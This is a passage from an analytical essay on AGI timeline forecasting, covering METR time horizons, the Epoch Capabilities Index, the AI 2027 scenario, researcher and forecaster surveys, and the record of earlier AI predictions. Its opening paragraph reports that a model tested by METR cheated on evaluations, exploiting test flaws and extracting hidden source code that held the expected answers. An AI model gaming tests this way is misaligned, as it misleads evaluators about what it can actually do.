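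Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In some attempts the model exploited flaws in the test to learn about hidden checks, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR can count such attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and the horizon depends heavily on which it chooses. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them all as failures may understate what it could have done without cheating.

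Longer tasks would help, but their difficulty might not increase with length in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply. A steady trend in ability would then produce a sudden jump or a stall in the time horizon.

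METR has since put more weight on other tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments, to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

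This makes even modest forecasts difficult to check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra says that her median forecast in January for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. The current task suite cannot reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, much as examiners can compare students who took different exams if enough of the questions overlap. New benchmarks can extend the scale when old ones become too easy, and the index doesn't require timing people on month-long tasks.

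Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, at least for the models METR has measured. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's trend since 2023.

Going from an 80% horizon of four hours to one of 2,000 hours requires nine doublings, or 45 points, which would take a little over three years at the present pace. AI would then complete year-long tasks with 80% success around the middle of 2029. However, nobody has tested the rule at horizons nearly this long.

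The agreement between the two measures suggests that METR's trend is not just a result of its particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement within METR's own data when they estimated each AI system's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

But an index score has no obvious meaning in human terms. A horizon of one year at least describes a kind of work, whereas the index doesn't define 180, 200 or any other score as human-level intelligence. To get a date from the index, a forecaster needs a threshold from another source, and the one in the rule of thumb comes from METR.

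### From a horizon to an automated coder

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that programs as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecasters had to guess how long a horizon such a coder would need, and how the horizon would grow.

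They gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to a faster kind, which they called superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

10 × *D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

This never exceeds 10 × *D*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028.

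The argument for faster growth is that people do not seem to need many new skills to go from a one-year project to a two-year project. A system that could plan, notice its mistakes and learn as it went could presumably work for any length of time. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, accepts that there is a good argument for AGI having an infinite horizon, and so for growth eventually becoming faster than exponential, but adds that there is little data on how much faster.

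A physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. He objected that the superexponential curve came with little justification and fitted the past data poorly when run backwards. He also showed that with this curve, the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start.

The formula confirms the last point. Suppose a superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach that length from 15 minutes and from 15 seconds.

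| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |

A starting horizon 60 times lower delays the coder by more than two years under exponential growth, but by four months under superexponential growth. The assumed shape of the curve therefore determines most of the answer before any measurement is used. This would be less of a problem if a forecaster who assumed a lower starting horizon also assumed a slower first doubling, but the model set the two separately.

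Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms and revised the model. He still defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds, arguing that the horizon must become infinite at some point if AI is to match people at projects of any length. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

The data since then do not settle whether the doublings are steady or accelerating. In August 2025 a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, while the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, writes that the horizon passed three hours in April 2026, so the line was only months early. The four doublings from 15 minutes to four hours took about 14 months,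 compared with about 12 months for steady 89-day doublings and 15 for the accelerating curve. These differences are well within measurement error.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its compute-based forecast of the Automated Coder. That forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. According to METR's January note, changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, moves the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

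In April 2026, before the small revision in August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was about mid-2028 and Lifland's was about mid-2030. These medians combine the model's output with each forecaster's own judgement.

To get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, *AI 2027* estimates how long the remaining research would take people working alone, and divides that by how much AI speeds it up. In its scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes research about five times as fast, so work that would have taken people four years takes under ten months. Better AI then speeds up research further, and superintelligence follows by December. METR's horizons do not measure these speed-ups, so the last nine months of the scenario rest on much weaker evidence than the forecast of the superhuman coder.

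### Whether a year-long software task would exceed human intelligence

If an AI system did reach a 50% horizon of one working year in 2028, it would complete about half of software projects of that length, provided they resembled METR's tasks. This would be an extraordinary ability, but it would not by itself satisfy most definitions of AGI, let alone superintelligence.

As with the workplace tasks of Mertens and colleagues, requiring 99% success delays the date. If *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so a 99% chance of success on a year-long task requires a 50% horizon of 99 working years. Reaching that horizon takes 6.6 more doublings, or another two years and two months if the horizon doubles every four months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* explores a different curve, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human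 working time. That curve requires a 50% horizon of 69 working years. Both figures are guesses about a part of the curve that nobody has measured. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains.

People are not 99% reliable either. In Kwa and colleagues' data, only 286 of 558 timed human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, or 51%. METR says many people failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so this is not a fair measure of human ability. Still, 50% success by a machine on very hard tasks may be closer to human performance than it sounds.

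The larger problem is that the horizon differs widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If the horizon doubles every four months, a gap of that size takes about two years to close. METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

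The method may not apply to some kinds of work. METR found little relation between human time and AI success in tasks that involve understanding video. Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relation across their much broader set of workplace tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. Machines fail at some spatial problems that people solve in seconds, and they finish almost instantly some calculations that would take a person years. His objection is stronger for intelligence in general than for METR's software tasks, where human time predicts AI success well.

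METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Each comes with complete instructions, stands alone and has a result that software can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such contrived tasks, timed on a small and biased sample of people, reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues did find that models performed worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback or changing circumstances. But performance on those tasks improved at a similar rate, which suggests that messiness only delays when models reach a given level of performance. A biased sample of people would shift all the horizons up or down without changing the doubling time, unless the bias grew with task length.

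Naam has stronger evidence of a gap because his figures come from work inside AI companies. On tasks that staff gave to AI models, the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Part of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are less familiar with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's staff know their code as well as those maintainers, familiarity accounts for most of the 33-fold difference and leaves a factor of about two to seven. Even a constant 33-fold gap would delay the date by only five doublings. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon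 grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Five months is a short period, though, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

It is also unclear exactly what a year-long task would involve. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Most projects that take a person a year involve colleagues, changing goals and decisions about what is worth doing, but none of METR's tasks require working with another person. An AI might therefore have a one-year horizon if a manager corrected it every week, but a much shorter one if it had to run the project alone.

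Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concluded that the original METR study provided little evidence about when AI would replace most workers. That still seems right about the measurements themselves. A long software horizon is better evidence that AI will transform programming than that it will replace most workers. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering forecasts of late AGI if AI can autonomously complete software projects of several weeks.

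*AI 2027* relies less on the time horizon, because it does not claim that a superhuman coder is already superintelligent. It predicts that the coder will speed up the research that produces the missing abilities. METR's "expenditure horizon" tests this more directly, by finding the budget below which an AI improves a system more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that when six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model made training about 1.5% faster. People had already made 82 improvements to the same system, so little may have been left to find. However, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Even a doubled pace is well short of the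 fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumed for its superhuman coder.

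## Asking experts, forecasters and AI company leaders

METR's trend measures software work, so a forecaster who wants a date for intelligence in general has to judge how far other abilities lag behind. She can consult people who know the field, or people who have forecast other things well. Their recent forecasts of when machines will match or surpass people at most work range from 2027 to the end of the century.

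### How the AI Impacts surveys work

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led four surveys of AI researchers with almost identical questions. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the project contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for the first survey, and 21% replied. In 2023 it invited about 18,500 authors from six conferences and journals, and 15% replied.

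The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a 10% response rate, with 1,580 respondents left after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away | Even chance that all occupations can be automated by |
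|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2042 forecast was published recently, but respondents gave it before any of the 2025 and 2026 models came out.

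Most people don't reply, so the results could depend on who does. This was a problem for an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers.

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach, pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page, so few quit because of the questions they saw. The known biases probably make the published date too late. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and were less likely to reply. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from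 the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds authors to survey.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Half name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. Averaging the resulting curves gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 95%, the average is 36%, but the median is 10%.

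Grace and colleagues also asked about progress after HLMI. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The typical respondent therefore expects much slower progress towards superintelligence than *AI 2027*, which puts it nine months after the superhuman coder. Answers have barely changed since 2016.

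### The gap between tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between the dates for all tasks and all occupations is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about tasks and a different 774 about occupations, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But it chose the groups at random, so they should have held much the same views, and the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

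Adamczewski (2024) published the raw survey answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people who gave chances for fixed years, the median chance that machines could do all tasks within 20 years was 30%, and the median for all occupations was 2%.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The average chances within 20 years were 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. For disruption alone to account for the difference, researchers would have to think there is a roughly 65% chance that something seriously disrupts science within 20 years.

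The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date for all occupations. The most popular choices were in computing and mathematics, so many respondents apparently expected work like their own to be automated last. Respondents may also have thought about physical work only when the question was about jobs. Or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when the machines could do the work.

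The gap was still 56 years in the fourth survey, and its organisers say the reason is unclear. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. Adamczewski also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the date for occupations, which makes researchers look more confident of an early arrival than they are.

### Other effects of wording and arithmetic

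Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, or by 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 34 years, or by 2057. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which question format produces better forecasts.

In a separate 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) similarly found that asking for years instead of probabilities shortened the expected wait by 57%. They also recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey. The group's combined date for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

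The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median curve instead of the average, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He had little confidence that the median was better than the average. The 2023 survey therefore gives a 50% chance by 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question and how the answers are combined.

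Individual answers vary even more. The middle half of Adamczewski's pooled respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026.

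The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

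News reports can easily drop the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

The panel is also predicting its own future opinion. Informed people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so a majority might not accept that AGI exists until years after the first system meets the definition. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving a similarly framed question.

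### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. Both list specific tests that a single system must pass.

The question about "weakly general" AI requires a system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The more demanding question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on programming problems and on exam questions from many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions.

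In late July 2026 the community forecast August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strong one, with nearly 2,000 forecasters on each. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on these questions had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or about 2030. If so, the forecast date for the strong version is no earlier after a year of rapid progress, and may be slightly later.

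Specific tests prevent arguments about whether the event has happened, but they can fail to measure what the question is about. A system that does most office work might not count because nobody has tested it on assembling a model car, while one that passes all four of the stronger tests might still be unable to run a small business.

### Company leaders and their staff

People who run AI companies give the earliest dates. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues put some leaders' forecasts at one to four years away. Demis Hassabis's current date of 2028 or 2029 falls within that range, but he reached it only recently. According to Tom's Guide, he said in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030 or sooner.

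The middle of Hassabis's range has therefore moved more than four years closer in less than a year. He describes himself as "updating nearer and nearer". A forecaster who expects to keep revising in one direction should make the whole revision now, since he believes later evidence will justify it. Either Hassabis's true estimate is earlier than 2028, or he has been surprised several times in a row.

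He has a business reason to favour early dates, which help his company attract investors, customers and staff. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. But he sees models and research plans that outsiders don't. By Todd's scoring, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, while most other groups expected too little progress.

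Early access to models cannot justify a very large difference in dates, though. If a company's best unreleased model is six months ahead of anything public, its staff can see six months further along the trend. That might move a forecast by half a year or so, but not from 2050 to 2028. The rest of the difference would have to come from insiders knowing something about how to solve the remaining problems, or having a different view of how hard they are.

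AI company employees can have motives besides promoting their products. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, personally expects "broadly superhuman AI" around the end of 2027, meaning systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field. He also wants AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. A wish to promote Anthropic's products is a poor explanation for that position, but someone who wants a slowdown also has a reason to stress early dates.

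*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Some of this difference probably reflects experience. Of the staff, 59% say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use it at work. But today's models are unusually well suited to jobs at software companies, so both groups could be right about their own work. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Asking staff for their forecasts when they are hired, and again a year later, would help separate the two effects.

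### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

| Who gave the date | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tao Lin, 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best expert in almost every field | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four weaker tests | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four stronger tests | 2032 |
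| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Asking the same people about several definitions shows that the definition affects the forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50.

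Definitions probably don't explain most of the differences between groups, because the groups with the hardest definitions often don't give the latest dates. The AI researchers' definition requires a machine to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such a machine would easily meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The panel's date should therefore be earlier than the researchers', but it is eight years later, or about fifteen without the condition. Some of that gap could be the time it takes for a system to go on sale and for the panel to agree that it qualifies. Lin's standard for non-physical work is also stricter than the panel's, because he compares machines with the best expert rather than the 90th percentile, yet his date is more than twenty years earlier.

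So different definitions can't explain why insiders expect AGI in the next few years and the panel expects it around mid-century. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, writing that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines.

Experts disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). All accepted that AI might eventually improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies.

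This could account for most of the gap. Suppose the remaining research would take 24 years at the pace of 2026, which gives 2050. If AI makes research five times as fast from 2028, the last 22 years of work take about four and a half, which gives 2032. Two people who agree about today's systems, the definition and the work left to do could therefore give dates 18 years apart if only one of them expects this speed-up.

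### Whether respondents have evidence of their own

A survey adds most to a trend line when its respondents know things the trend leaves out. Researchers know their own areas, and in a 2023 survey most said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, though the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years.

But the public success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 seems a more likely cause of the big shift between 2022 and 2023 than new knowledge of particular problems among the 2,778 respondents. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, which cut the remaining wait by about a third. The surveys also covered 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and respondents expected most of them within ten years. Cutting those waits by a third would have brought the dates forward by up to three years, but the average change was one year,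 and the dates for 11 of the tasks moved later. Respondents changed their minds much more about the distant goal than about the steps they were best placed to judge.

Forecasts vary with the forecaster's background more than they should if the dates rest mainly on technical evidence. Forecast dates differed by 11 years between people who took their first degrees in different places, though where someone studied has little bearing on when machines will surpass people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of two general AI conferences.

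Respondents don't seem to copy one another's dates. In 2023, 90% thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "not much" or "a moderate amount". Yet when researchers named the year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. People who were following their colleagues' forecasts would presumably know how widely those forecasts differ.

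The panel's experts also do not simply extend the published trends. When the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon in April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. They either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was much closer to the trend.

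Even so, respondents who think separately can make the same mistake, because they read the same news and try the same models. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average forecast is only as reliable as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

people with independent errors. For 1,580 respondents and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about ten people. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero in a field where a single product launch can change so many minds.

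The same problem applies to agreement between methods. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it independently. However, the people who use these methods have watched the same systems improve, and many read each other's forecasts. Their agreement is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than most of them expected, but much weaker evidence for any particular date, because they could all be misjudging the same remaining obstacle.

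## How earlier forecasts have scored

Forecasters who agree could all be misjudging the same obstacle, so it helps to check forecasts whose dates have already passed. AI researchers have published forecasts since the 1950s, and the best-known early ones predicted machines that did not exist by the given dates. Forecasts made since 2024 have more often underestimated progress, though most of them concern test scores and company revenue, which are much more modest milestones than human-level intelligence.

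### Simon, Minsky and other early dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. By 1985 chess programs had reached master level, and companies were using expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as choosing the parts for a customer's computer order. But no machine could hold an ordinary conversation, tidy a room or learn a new trade. More than sixty years after Simon's forecast, machines still can't do every kind of work.

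Simon had made narrower forecasts with his colleague Allen Newell in the late 1950s. They expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and another would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast took about forty years to come true. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, though whether that theorem is important enough to count is debatable.

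The boldest forecast appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot that could plan a route between rooms and push blocks. The article quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed by 1978, the end of that period. One computer program could suggest treatments for blood infections, and another could discuss a simulated table of toy blocks, but neither could do anything else.

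Critics of AI have also made wrong predictions. In a talk on past predictions, Armstrong says the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected something close to AGI after a few months' work. This is a little unfair to them, since they had promised only a significant advance on some of the problems. He contrasts them with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases, including these two. One of its lessons is that experts tend to be overconfident.

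People remember these predictions because they failed badly, which makes them a poor sample of what researchers thought. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie conducted after a lecture and published in 1973. Most of the computer scientists he surveyed apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

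Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey. Michie's whole survey therefore counted as much as one journalist's guess.

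An old joke says that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In the sample, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would have fallen in any ten-year window, so they do seem to cluster somewhat. But Armstrong chose the window after looking at the data. In a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, he wrote that 15 to 25 years fit better than the usual stereotype of 20 to 30. Choosing a window to fit the data tends to make the clustering look somewhat stronger than it would in a window chosen beforehand.

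Armstrong and Sotala suggest a motive for such dates. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets credit for working on something important, and is unlikely to face the consequences if nothing happens. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI for about the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The law may describe a few people, but not most. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

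Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their predicted waits for human-level AI were similar to those in the predictions that were still open. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be resolved only by its date passing, so every resolved forecast is a failure. These failures therefore don't show that forecasters are always too optimistic. Suppose that the true date is 2040 and that forecasts are spread evenly from 1980 to 2100, which makes them right on average. By the end of 2026, about 39% of them would have expired, all of them too early, while the forecasts that were too late could not yet be shown to be wrong.

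Published forecasts may be too early. AI Impacts points out that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, but still potentially fairly informative.

### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The column they used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. This classed experts who gave reasons as non-experts and could class non-experts who relied on experts as experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups.

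Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differed a lot, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who had chosen to work on AGI gave dates much like the futurists', while other AI researchers were more cautious. These differences don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future.

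Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical case against experts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI gets neither the repetition nor the feedback. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can often estimate how long hard work will take, but not how long it will take to have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for so long that they doubted anyone was about to solve it.

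The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away fits some recent forecasts better than others. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in December 2024, which is within Armstrong's window. Some company leaders give dates only one to four years away, which is outside it. Unlike most forecasts in the 2012 sample, theirs can be checked soon.

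### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is unusual in having published long lists of predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades, so other people can check his record.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports how volunteers graded 172 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false). Nine volunteers worked directly with Armstrong, and one of them graded the entire list. A separate group graded predictions through the website Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

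| Graded by | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

(In the first row, "true" combines the predictions that Kurzweil called entirely correct and essentially correct.)

A score of 42% is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. Armstrong thought it was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". The score is hard to judge more precisely because nobody had graded a similar list by another forecaster from 1999, and there is no obvious way to estimate how many such predictions would come true by luck.

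The twenty-year predictions did much worse than the ten-year ones, and more than half were plainly false. Many of the failures involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was really in the room.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 comes from the same book, published 30 years earlier. If his predictions tend to come true ten years late, the date should move to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it should move to 2059. But neither correction fits all his predictions. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion in 1998, a year later than it did. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* also thought his predictions about software had held up much better than those about hardware and biology, with speech recognition and translation arriving roughly in time for his 2019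 predictions. A forecast of AI is mostly about software, so it probably deserves to be taken more seriously than his overall score would imply.

### How one book can score 94% or 42%

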